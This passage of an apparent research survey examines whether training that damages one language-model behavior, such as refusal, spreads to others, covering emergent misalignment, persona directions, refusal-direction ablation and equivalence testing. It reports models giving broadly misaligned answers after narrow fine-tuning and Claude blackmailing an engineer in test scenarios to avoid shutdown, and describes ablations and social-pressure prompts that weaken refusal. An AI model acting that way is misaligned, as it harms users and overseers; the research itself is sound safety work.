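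*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a 2026 benchmark, includes several of these controls. It measures changes in eight misaligned behaviors, pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, and reports ability, coherence and refusal separately.

### Narrow training that causes broad misbehavior

The best-known evidence of spread comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Most of this misbehavior disappeared when the examples presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

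The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. On the selected questions, the rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 but under 5% for an open Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) proposes a common cause. A sparse autoencoder applied to GPT-4o revealed a "misaligned persona" feature that existed before the narrow training and became more active after it. Steering with the feature could increase or reduce the misbehavior. On this account, a model trained on bad code or bad advice starts to act like the kind of character who would produce it, and that character also behaves badly in other situations.

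*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) computes a difference-of-means direction for each of several traits, such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. After fine-tuning, a researcher can compare shifts in these traits by projecting the change in the model's average activations onto each direction. If training on sycophantic answers also moves the activations along the hallucination direction, that is an early sign of spread. As with any comparison of directions, the researcher still needs a behavioral test to check whether the model's behavior changed.

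Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* that different narrow datasets produce similar directions. Newer results differ on how similar these directions are. Nadaf found that the activation shifts in three models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice had a similarity index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions that separated misaligned from aligned answers in models trained on four datasets. After correcting for the uneven spread of activations across dimensions, they found cosines of only 0.03 to 0.27 between datasets, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between repeated training runs on the same code dataset.

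The correction accounts for some of the disagreement. It reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. But Drake and Eberstadt also tested the difference by ablation. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction cut the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code did not reduce it. The directions therefore probably have a limited part in common.

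Damage can also spread more strongly in one direction than the other. In Nadaf's models, training on bad financial advice shifted the log-probability margin between misaligned and aligned answers to medical questions by 51 units, while training on bad medical advice shifted the margin on financial questions by 11.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that emergently misaligned models can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions. A developer who cares about refusal could therefore see a single misalignment score rise sharply while refusal stays the same.

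Honesty may be more vulnerable. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty on the MASK benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%. Treating the rise in misaligned answers as the loss of A gives a transfer ratio of 10.1/40.7, or 0.25. However, the paper compares the fine-tuned model with the original, not with one trained on sound financial advice, so part of the drop in honesty could be a general effect of fine-tuning.

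The same paper then reports steering the damaged model toward honesty. Two versions of the steering raised its MASK score to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above the original, and cut the misaligned rate to 24.2% and 20.8%. Steering toward honesty also undid about half of the other damage, which suggests some overlap between the two kinds of damage.

### How the training method changes the spread

The same training data can cause broad damage under one training method and almost none under another. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, whose rank limits the number of independent directions in the change.

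Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time after LoRA training and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. In a separate comparison of LoRA ranks, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while the rate of insecure code rose from 1.4% to 5.4%. Dividing the rate of misaligned answers by the rate of insecure code gives a rough transfer ratio, which falls from about 7 to about 0.2, although the rates of insecure code are low and noisy.

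Their explanation is that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the narrow skill of writing insecure code, so it strengthens an existing persona that happens to write such code. A larger update can learn the skill directly. Training on bad medical advice caused misaligned answers about 22% of the time even under full fine-tuning, which they suggest is because learning to give such advice is already close to being broadly misaligned. The explanation is plausible, but it is unclear how widely it applies, because training the 7B and 14B versions of the model on insecure code caused little misalignment at any rank.

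A transfer ratio therefore depends on the training procedure as well as the two behaviors. A developer whose customers use LoRA should not rely on a ratio measured with full fine-tuning.

Some of the evidence for emergent misalignment is also less robust than the early results suggested. In Nadaf's experiments with Qwen2.5-14B, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the same code with an educational framing did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it was highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. The paper also tested the claim that a little further training quickly reverses the misalignment, and most of the apparent recovery disappeared when it controlled for response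 length.

### Sycophancy and refusal in three Qwen3.5 models

A model that is less eager to please might also be less willing to help with harmful requests. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, tested this in three Qwen3.5 base models (2B, 9B and 35B-A3B). In each model, they compared sycophantic and independent answers to the same requests and selected the sparse-autoencoder feature that differed most between the two kinds of answer.

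They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. During training, they added a multiple β of the feature's direction to the activations, then removed it before testing. Pushing the activations toward sycophancy during training can leave the model less sycophantic afterward, because the weights have less sycophancy to learn.

A simple model from the paper shows why. Let a be the amount of the direction that the model produces by itself, a₀ its starting value and t the value that fits the training data. If training minimizes

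(w/2)(a + β − t)² + (ρ/2)(a − a₀)²

where w is the pressure to fit the data and ρ the resistance to change, then the model ends up with

a = [w(t − β) + ρa₀] / (w + ρ)

With w = 3, ρ = 1, t = 8 and a₀ = 0, training without the addition gives a = 6. Setting β to 4 gives a = 3, and setting it to −4 gives a = 9.

The method substantially reduced sycophancy but barely changed refusals of direct harmful requests. The largest model gave sycophantic answers to 345 of 400 test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning and to 131 after training with β = 5, a relative drop of 62.0%. Refusals rose from 237 to 242 out of 296, a relative gain of 2.1%, and a difference of five requests could easily be chance. In percentage points, sycophancy fell by 53.5 and refusal rose by 1.7, so the transfer ratio was 0.03.

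The other models showed no stronger evidence of a link. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal by 7.1. In the 9B model, sycophancy fell sharply and refusal fell slightly. Negative values of β made all three models more sycophantic but did not consistently weaken refusal. Training with random features could match or exceed the refusal gains, so even the largest model's small improvement in refusal may be unrelated to sycophancy.

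Wang and colleagues then added social pressure to the same 296 requests by ending each one with a few sentences of praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and an appeal for a direct answer. In the largest model, ordinary sycophancy training reduced refusals from 272 to 190 under this pressure, but from 263 to 238 on the direct requests. A model trained with β = 30 refused 268 of the pressured requests, recovering 95% of the loss. The selected 9B model recovered 57% of its loss, and the selected 2B model refused more often than before any fine-tuning.

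Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training with β = 30 lowered sycophancy in the largest model by about 60 points. It also raised refusal by 26.4 points under pressure and 5.4 points on direct requests, which gives transfer ratios of about 0.44 and 0.09.

This kind of dependence can arise even if the model recognizes harm without using anything related to sycophancy. Suppose the model refuses when h − ps is above zero, where h is its internal measure of harm, s is its eagerness to please, and p is the amount of social pressure in the prompt. Suppose also that h is 5 and sycophancy training raises s from 2 to 6. When p is 0, the model refuses both before and after training. When p is 1, training lowers h − ps from 3 to −1, so the model complies. In this example, refusal depends on sycophancy only when the prompt contains social pressure.

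The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The 2B model doesn't fit the pattern, because the version that recovered refusal under pressure also refused 224 direct requests, compared with 124 after ordinary fine-tuning, a larger gain than it made under pressure. Wang and colleagues used one training seed and report no random-feature controls for the pressure test. Since the pressure sentences also tell the model to answer directly, and some tell it not to refuse, the recovered models may be less obedient rather than less sycophantic.

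Harmful requests were one of the seven kinds of prompt used to find the sycophancy feature, so the feature may partly reflect willingness to help with harm. A cleaner test would leave out the harmful requests, train a comparison model only on ordinary instructions, and repeat the pressure test with random features and several seeds.

### Whether improvements spread

A researcher can also reverse this design by improving behavior A and checking whether B improves. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this with Claude models at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They used fictional scenarios in which a model working as an agent could take an unethical action, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

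Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced this rate to 15%. When the examples also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits of a wider range of situations.

The improvement spread better with a quite different dataset, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of this data improved behavior on the scenarios as much as 85 million tokens of scenario-like data, and the resulting model had the best overall score on the audits. Two models can therefore improve equally on A but differ in how much they improve on B, depending on how they were trained.

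The result depended on both the subject of the examples and a rewriting step, in which Claude revised each advice response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice data works because it teaches the principles behind good behavior, but they did not test whether advising and acting share an internal mechanism.

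Their best result is also probably atypical, because they tried many datasets. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

If training changes one behavior but not the other, that is weaker evidence that the two are independent when the change is an improvement than when it is damage. Suppose refusing and admitting ignorance each depend on a shared part and a part of their own. Breaking the shared part damages both behaviors. But if refusal is poor because its own part is weak, repairing that part improves refusal without improving admissions of ignorance.

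A larger version of the test would be fairly easy to arrange. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to improve on ten categories of alignment failure, one category at a time, without reducing their general ability. Scoring each of the ten models on the other nine categories would give 90 transfer ratios.

### Whether the connection existed before training

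When training that damages one behavior also damages another, the two may have shared a mechanism beforehand, or the training may have created the connection. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes an experiment from the Anthropic Fellows Program that shows how training can do this. Researchers trained one copy of a model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by pro-American values, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by affordability. They then fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same cheese preferences. Afterward, the first copy favored pro-American positions on policy questions, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion.

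Liking cream cheese has no natural connection to foreign policy, so the documents must have created the connection that the fine-tuning used. Similarly, a developer who explains refusal and honesty by the same principle might make each behavior more reliable but also make the two more likely to fail together.

There is good evidence that part of the structure behind emergent misalignment exists before the harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf computed persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any such fine-tuning by having the model read identical text attributed to either a reckless or a cautious speaker. The directions for code, medicine, finance and sports overlapped with one another about 650 times as much as random directions did. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on questions before narrow training to predict which of those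 questions it would answer badly afterward.

A direction can exist in a model without two behaviors depending on it. The researcher should therefore run cross-ablation on the original model before fine-tuning it. If ablating the direction already impairs both behaviors, the later damage probably spread through an existing connection. If it impairs neither, training may have made the behaviors depend on the direction.

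If B appears unchanged after training against A, the two behaviors may still share a mechanism. The training may have been too short or too weak, or the test of B too coarse to detect a small change. The researcher can continue training until A has almost disappeared and use a continuous measure of B, such as the log-probability of an invented answer relative to an admission of ignorance. The researcher can also train another copy of the model directly against B for the same number of steps. If B hardly changes even then, its stability under training against A is not evidence that the behaviors are independent.

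### Holding a suspected direction fixed during training

A more decisive test is to block the suspected connection during training. The researcher repeats the damaging fine-tuning on A but removes the suspected common direction from the activations at every step, then lifts the restriction and tests both behaviors. If A still weakens but B no longer does, the direction carried the spread. Comparing the result with the same procedure on a control direction gives

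mediated share = 1 − T(suspected direction removed) / T(control direction removed)

If the transfer ratio is 0.30 with a control direction removed and 0.06 with the suspected direction removed, the suspected direction accounts for 80% of the spread. The calculation is meaningful only if A weakens substantially in both runs.

Nadaf's result fails that condition. Removing four persona directions throughout training on bad advice reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing four random directions left it at 27.5%. However, the model's score for giving bad advice in the domain it was trained on also fell, from 0.902 to 0.000. There was no damage to A that could spread, so the transfer ratio is undefined.

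This is still evidence that the persona directions matter for whether training on bad advice makes a model misaligned. But it doesn't show whether the model kept the narrow skill of giving bad advice. The score for that skill comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate, so anything that made all the answers more aligned would lower both. A model fine-tuned on a harmless task kept a perfect score under the same restriction, but Nadaf does not count this as independent evidence either. Nadaf did rule out that the effect came only from the persona directions' considerable overlap with the model's default assistant direction, because removing only the part that did not overlap still prevented all the misalignment. As in other ablations, though, random directions are a weak control.

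Drake and Eberstadt came closer to separating the two effects. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code while removing a single persona direction, which lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%. Removing a random direction instead lowered it only to 4.4%. The model kept its coding skill. If it learned to write insecure code equally well whichever direction was removed, the persona direction mediated 1 − 1.6/4.4, or 64%, of the broad misalignment. They also describe earlier work on concept ablation fine-tuning, which removed directions during training but not during testing. It reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another.

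The restriction must remove the direction rather than push against it. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model away from the persona direction during training on bad medical advice, the average misalignment rate across three seeds roughly doubled, from 24.2% to 49.7%. Steering along random directions gave rates of 15.5 to 19.4%. Training had to overcome the steering, so the model learned more of the persona, and the excess remained after the steering stopped. Wang and colleagues found the same compensation with negative β.

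Where the restriction acts also matters. When Nadaf prevented the weights from changing along the persona directions, instead of removing those directions from the activations, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. This is possibly because the weights could still change in other ways that made later activations contain more of the persona. A researcher who tested only the weight restriction might wrongly conclude that the directions had no role in the spread.

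Removing the direction after training reduced misalignment by 36% in Nadaf's model, far less than removing it throughout training. The two tests measure different things, because a direction may be necessary for the damage to form even if the finished model can show much of that damage without it.

These methods remove the direction by setting its component to zero, so none of them quite holds it fixed. If the model normally uses the direction both to refuse and to admit ignorance, removing it can damage both behaviors before the fine-tuning has any effect. A better version would run the original model on the same text and copy its component along the direction into the model being trained. The direction could then keep its normal role without carrying any changes from the fine-tuning.

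An obvious candidate for a mechanism shared by refusing and admitting ignorance is the common direction for declining that Son and colleagues found. A researcher would train two models to comply with harmful requests, holding this direction at its original values in only one of them. If both models stopped refusing, but only the unconstrained one also began to invent biographies, the damage must have spread through that direction. If both began to do so, the damage must have spread at least partly by another route, and the researcher could repeat the test with a different candidate, such as the persona direction.

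## A test case in which the methods disagree

Several studies have compared refusing harmful requests with admitting ignorance, and their results conflict. In Gemma-2-9B, Aaliyan found a cosine of 0.12 between the directions for the two behaviors, while Son and colleagues found 0.71.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Aaliyan presented the first result at the ICML 2026 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. In the main experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, Aaliyan computed each direction as a difference of means over contrasting prompts. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.049 across all layers and never exceeded 0.183. In Qwen3-8B, it was −0.039 at the layer that worked best for refusal.

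Aaliyan then tried cross-ablation at various strengths and sets of layers. The most effective ablation of the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 16%. Admissions of ignorance rose from 82% to 88%, but the change was not significant. All four rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit a test with 50 prompts per behavior. With so few prompts, the experiment could easily miss a real drop of a few percentage points in admissions of ignorance.

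Ablating the direction for admitting ignorance had little effect. The result is therefore only a single dissociation, and it does not show whether the model would still refuse if it stopped admitting ignorance.

A linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly at the selected layer, so the activations contain the relevant information. But the probe may have detected differences in the questions themselves. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) checked for this on questions that small models either declined or answered wrongly. Its probes predicted which would happen 7 points more accurately in Qwen3-1.7B, and 16 points more accurately in Gemma 2 2B, than the best classifier that used only features of the question.

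### Closely aligned directions

For each of their six models, Son and colleagues reported the cosine at the layer where the two directions were most alike. It ranged from 0.699 to 0.794, and the layers were between a quarter and half of the way through the network. Two newer models gave similar values, as did a second collection of 125 matched sets that the researchers derived from XSTest.

In their "commit-then-specify" account, the model first commits to declining and supplies the reason later. They suggest that refusal relies mostly on the shared commitment, while admitting ignorance relies more on the later stage. This would explain why their probes transferred better from harmful requests to unanswerable questions than the other way around.

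To find the responsible components in the three retrained models, they ranked attention heads by how much each wrote along the common direction. Ablating the top five heads reduced the activations' projection onto that direction more than ablating random heads did. This is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because they had selected the heads for contributing to that projection. They also didn't measure whether the models still declined after the ablation. In Llama and Qwen, the top heads were in the last fifth of the network, which is late for a commitment that supposedly forms early.

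They tested behavior by adding each direction to the activations on acceptable prompts. Adding either one generally made the models decline more often, with a large effect in the retrained Llama model and a small one in Gemma. They counted declined prompts by searching for stock phrases, which can give a wrong count. When Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B toward declining questions it had answered wrongly, most of its answers began like refusals, but only about a third were refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without steering, gave the same proportion.

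The two studies' cosines conflict, but Son and colleagues' results do not contradict Aaliyan's cross-ablation because Son and colleagues never removed either direction to see which behavior stopped. Both directions may be able to trigger declining even if admitting ignorance does not depend on the refusal direction.

### The size of the common component

Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction lies along a common component, and conclude that the two behaviors mostly share a direction. But this number follows entirely from the cosine. They defined the common direction as the bisector, which points halfway between the two. If a and b have length one and cosine c, then a + b has length √(2 + 2c), and the projection of a onto the bisector is

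a · (a + b) / |a + b| = (1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c) / 2)

If two directions have a cosine of 0.70 with each other, each has a cosine of 0.92 with their common component. A cosine of 0.79 gives 0.95, and Aaliyan's average cosine of 0.049 would give 0.72. Even perpendicular directions, which have nothing in common, give 0.71. The common component therefore adds no evidence beyond the original cosine, and it makes the overlap look larger.

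Similar algebra weakens part of the evidence for late specialization. After subtracting the projections onto the bisector, the remainders of a and b are exact opposites, because a + b lies along the bisector. Son and colleagues measured both shifts throughout the network along the final-layer remainder for unanswerable questions. The shifts stayed near zero for most of the network, then moved in opposite directions in the last layers. The algebra guarantees their opposite signs at the final layer. The low values in earlier layers are more informative, but activations tend to grow from layer to layer, and the analysis did not rescale the shifts to account for that growth.

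The words that the directions favor are better evidence that the grounds for declining appear in late layers. In the final layer of the retrained Llama model, the difference between the two directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". In one example, adding the remainder for unanswerable questions made a model cite missing information, while adding the one for harmful requests made it cite safety. Because the remainders are opposites, both interventions steer along the same direction with opposite signs.

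Son and colleagues also trained two further kinds of probe. One separated all declined prompts from all acceptable ones, with an AUROC about 0.45 above the level for shuffled labels. A probe could do this even if the two directions were perpendicular, by using their sum. The other kind was trained to separate harmful requests from unanswerable questions, and its AUROC was only about 0.11 above the shuffled level. This low score is better evidence that the similarity is real, because if the two shifts were perpendicular and started from similar controls, the two kinds of declined prompt should be at least as easy to tell apart as a declined prompt and its control. However, the pattern held at every layer, which is hard to reconcile with the last layers clearly distinguishing the two grounds for declining.

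### Explaining the different cosines

The choice of model cannot explain the conflict, since Gemma-2-9B gave both a low and a high value. The special training that Son and colleagues gave three of their models cannot explain it either, because the original versions had slightly higher cosines (0.711 to 0.794) than the retrained ones (0.699 to 0.750). Reporting the best layer instead of an average also makes little difference, because even Aaliyan's highest value was 0.183.

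Token position probably isn't the main reason either. Itai and colleagues took activations from the last token of the prompt, as Son and colleagues did, but found a cosine of only 0.19 between the directions for harmful requests and missing knowledge. (They compared the layers where each direction worked best, which were two layers apart.)

Selecting prompts that every model declines should raise the cosine, but probably not by much. Suppose each direction consists of a common part, present only when the model declines, and a perpendicular part specific to the behavior. Suppose also that the cosine is 0.75 when the model declines every prompt. If the model declined only 98% of the harmful requests and 82% of the unanswerable questions, as Aaliyan's model did before ablation, the common parts would shrink in proportion and the cosine would fall only to about 0.70.

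A more promising explanation is that the studies matched their prompts differently. Itai and colleagues matched prompts within each behavior. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real name in a trivia question with an invented one, and for harm, they replaced a harmful action in an instruction with a harmless one. The resulting directions steered Qwen3-4B more effectively than directions from unmatched prompts, but their cosine was still low, so matching within each behavior is not enough to produce a high value. Son and colleagues also matched prompts across behaviors, so that the harmful request and the unanswerable question had the same topic and form.

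Matching prompts across behaviors could reveal a hidden similarity. Differences in topic or wording add an unwanted part to each direction, which usually lowers the cosine. Suppose the true cosine is 0.75 and only the direction for admitting ignorance has an unwanted part, perpendicular to everything else. For the cosine to fall to 0.18, the unwanted part would have to be about four times as long as the real part. That is large, but it would help explain why ablating this direction had so little effect in Aaliyan's experiment.

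Matching could also create a similarity. When Son and colleagues had a language model write the acceptable prompts, they gave it a worked example about finding a phone number:

| | Declined prompt asks for the number of | Acceptable prompt asks for the number of |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | A character from a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Harmful | A named resident of the user's building | The building's management office |

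Both acceptable prompts replace a person with an institution. After subtraction, both directions therefore include the difference between people and institutions, which has nothing to do with declining. If this were all the directions shared, it would have to contribute a part about 1.7 times as long as everything specific to either behavior to produce a cosine of 0.75, so it probably explains only some of the similarity. An easy check would be to rewrite the acceptable prompts so that they still ask about a person, such as a member of Congress with a public office number.

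General properties of the prompts, such as topic and format, can also greatly change the cosine between two directions. Du and Hu compared the refusal direction with a direction for impossible problems, such as calculating the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined (*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, 2026). They tested 11 models on math and code. The cosine averaged 0.240 but ranged from 0.057 to 0.781 across the 22 combinations of model and subject. They then removed the 100 dimensions along which activations for solvable problems varied most, which lowered the average to 0.097 and the highest value to 0.154.

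Applying the same correction to the matched sets would show how much of the high cosine depends on such general variation. But the comparison with Du and Hu's result is imperfect, because an impossible problem differs from a question about an unknown fact. Their models also almost never gave a standard refusal to an impossible problem. To capture the response more directly, Du and Hu computed another direction from impossible problems that a model either recognized as invalid or answered anyway. Its cosine with the refusal direction was still only 0.08.

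A low cosine is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it appears, because directions for the same behavior can also be far apart. Kazei used three methods to find directions for declining questions about unknown facts in Qwen3-1.7B. The angles between these directions ranged from 50 to 81 degrees (cosines of 0.64 to 0.16), but steering along any of them turned most invented answers into the openings of refusals. Aaliyan used the same method for both behaviors, so differences between methods do not explain Aaliyan's low cosines. Kazei's results still show that two directions with a cosine of 0.16 can control the same behavior.

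Matching across behaviors most likely explains the conflict, though general variation in the prompts may also contribute. The published results do not show whether the matching mainly reveals a shared decision to decline or mainly introduces a new similarity.

### Ignorance as the default

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suggest that the two behaviors start in opposite ways. The model's "can't answer" features are on by default, and recognizing a familiar name turns them off. This finding built on *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), which found features in Gemma models that respond almost exclusively to either known or unknown names. Refusal, by contrast, needs something to turn it on. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm during its initial training, and that fine-tuning then connects them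 to general features for harmful requests. As support, they report finding very few refusal features when they trained their feature-finding network only on text like that used in initial training.

In the graphs, features for the dialogue format feed both behaviors, and both kinds of answer often begin with "I". Neither similarity explains the high cosines. Son and colleagues used only prompts in dialogue format, so the format's contribution would largely cancel when they subtracted the acceptable prompts. The choice of the first word should matter most near the end of the network, but the cosine was highest in the first half.

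The two behaviors could still share a decision to decline that the graphs don't show. Lindsey and colleagues traced the behaviors on separate prompts and did not measure how much the graphs overlapped. They found the insight satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Changing the model's answers often took unusually strong interventions, and activating the features for unknown names did not make it decline to name Michael Jordan's sport. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they cannot show what causes those patterns. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports a notable overlap between the attention heads that contribute to hallucination and those that contribute to refusal.

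If the model admits ignorance by default, this could explain why Aaliyan's second ablation had so little effect. Suppose the activations' component along the direction for admitting ignorance is 0 for an unknown name and −10 for a known one, and the model answers only if the component is below −5. Ablation sets the component to 0, which changes nothing for the unknown name, so the model still admits ignorance. Subtracting 10 units instead would make the model treat the name as known and invent an answer.

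Steering results fit this explanation. Itai and colleagues made Qwen3-4B invent answers by subtracting its direction for missing knowledge. In one example, the model stopped saying that a fictional baseball team did not exist and gave a date for the team's last no-hitter. Kazei found that pushing Qwen3-1.7B away from declining turned most of its refusals into invented answers but left its correct answers intact. An easy test of the explanation is to ablate the direction, which should make a model claim ignorance about people it knows, such as Michael Jordan, because ablation would raise the component from −10 to 0.

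The difference between ablation and subtraction may also explain a second conflict. Itai and colleagues found that subtracting the harm direction could make a model invent answers, while Aaliyan found that ablating the refusal direction did not reduce admissions of ignorance. When a model is asked about an unknown person, its activations may have only a small component along the refusal direction. Ablation would then hardly change them, while a large subtraction would push them well outside their usual range. If so, admitting ignorance might not depend on the refusal direction in normal use, even though a strong push along that direction can suppress it. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation is tentative.

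### The experiment that would settle it

Refusing and admitting ignorance probably have different triggers and share some later part of the process, but the size of that part is unknown. Llama-3.1-8B can lose most of its refusals and still admit ignorance. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, refusals unrelated to safety also partly persisted after safety ablation, although none of the paper's categories isolated missing knowledge. The evidence is mixed on whether a model can admit ignorance less often and still refuse as before. When Itai and colleagues subtracted their direction for ambiguous questions, Qwen3-4B admitted ignorance less often but refused harmful requests almost as often as before. But intervening on their direction for missing knowledge also affected refusal.

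The most useful experiment would combine the matched prompts of Son and colleagues with Aaliyan's cross-ablation, in one model. The researcher would rewrite the acceptable prompts so that the sets don't share swaps, then compute the directions from half of the sets and test them on the rest. Ablating the refusal direction should be enough to disable refusal. To disable admissions of ignorance, the researcher would probably need to subtract their direction, or activate the features for known answers, until the model invented answers to most of the unanswerable questions. The researcher would then test each intervention on both behaviors, scoring whether the model gives harmful help or invents an answer.

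The researcher should also ablate both directions at once. Neither of Aaliyan's separate ablations did much to stop the model from admitting ignorance, as we would expect if either of two signals were enough to produce the behavior. One could be a general commitment to decline, and the other could be specific to missing knowledge. In that case, removing both would make the model invent answers. If admitting ignorance is instead the default, the model should keep doing so after the joint ablation and stop only when the researcher makes unknown names look known.

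Making unknown names look known to the model would also test the other half of the dissociation. If the model invented biographies but still refused harmful requests, refusal would not depend on whatever that intervention disabled. If it also began to comply with harmful requests, the researcher could restore the common direction to its normal value and see whether both behaviors recovered. If both did, that would be strong evidence for the common commitment that Son and colleagues propose.

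## What evidence would establish independence

A single experiment can show that two behaviors share a mechanism. If an attack stops a model from refusing and from admitting ignorance, and restoring one internal signal brings both behaviors back, then both depend on that signal. Independence is harder to show because it means no such signal exists, and testing ten candidates without success rules out only those ten.

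In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, for example, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest group of attention heads in GPT-2 small that carries the answer when the model completes a sentence with the right name. They needed only one working group of three to show that three heads are enough, but they had to rule out all 144 single heads and all 10,296 pairs to show that two are too few. A model with 1,000 heads would have about 166 million groups of three.

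They also proved that a finite experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism only if its data could distinguish the true mechanism from every mechanism that would make the claim false. The claim that disabling refusal has exactly zero effect on admissions of ignorance fails this condition, because the true effect could be too small to detect. The claim that the effect is under 3 percentage points can meet the condition.

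"Refusing and admitting ignorance are independent" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that, in one version of a model on short English prompts, any ablation of up to 50 neurons that halves refusals changes admissions of ignorance by at most 3 points. This specifies the size of effect that would contradict the claim, as well as the model version, inputs and interventions it covers. Results from outside that scope would not contradict it.

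The model version matters because retraining can change a mechanism without changing what the model does. He and colleagues compared GPT-2 models that differed only in the random seed used for training. All were at least 98.9% accurate on the name task, but by a strict standard some needed two heads and others three. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, proposes tying each piece of evidence to a specific system configuration, with an expiry date and a list of its dependencies, so that an update invalidates only the evidence it affects. Srivastava has not tested whether this improves decisions, but it would suit claims of independence well.

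### Testing for equivalence

Researchers often report that disabling one behavior had "no significant effect" on another. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this can mean either that the effect is small or that there were too few data to detect it. An equivalence test distinguishes the two. The researcher chooses the largest tolerable effect, then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. At the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the chosen bounds. Drug regulators use equivalence tests to decide whether two versions of a drug are interchangeable.

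In Aaliyan's cross-ablation, admissions of ignorance rose from 82% to 88%. If each rate comes from 50 prompts and we treat the two samples as independent, the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 18. So although the rise was not significant, the result fails an equivalence test with a 5-point margin.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends setting equivalence bounds in advance. A developer can derive them from the highest joint failure rate it would accept. Suppose refusal fails on 5% of dangerous requests, and the developer can accept both refusal and the backup safeguard failing on 1.1% of them. The backup may then fail on at most 22% of the requests that get past refusal (1.1/5). If it normally fails on 19%, the bound is an increase of 3 percentage points.

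Here is an invented test with that margin. A model admits ignorance on 810 of 1,000 unanswerable questions under a control ablation and on 800 after an ablation that disables refusal. On 35 questions it switches from admitting ignorance to inventing an answer, and on 25 it switches the other way. With b and c for these two counts and n for the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

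√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(60 − 0.1) / 1,000 ≈ 0.77 points

The 90% confidence interval for the change is −1.0 ± 1.645 × 0.77, or −2.3 to +0.3 points. The whole interval lies within 3 points of zero, so the result supports independence for this ablation and these questions. With a margin of 2 points, the result would be inconclusive.

An effect can also be statistically significant and still be small enough for the developer to tolerate. If the test had 10,000 questions and the same proportions switched, the interval would run from −1.4 to −0.6. Because that interval excludes zero, the ablation would clearly have some effect, but the effect would be within the limit the developer had already set.

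A developer who only wants a backup can ignore increases in admissions of ignorance and test whether any decrease after the ablation is small enough. Showing mechanistic independence requires bounding the change in both directions, because a large increase would also show that the ablation affects the second behavior.

The calculation treats the questions as independent. If many are variations on the same question, the true uncertainty is larger than the calculated one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula that corrects for this.

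A claim that covers several interventions must pass a test for each one. This protects against false claims but makes true ones harder to support. If two behaviors are independent and each of ten separate tests has a 90% chance of confirming it, all ten will do so only about 35% of the time. Each test therefore needs a larger sample than it would if it were the only one.

### How much a record without joint failures shows

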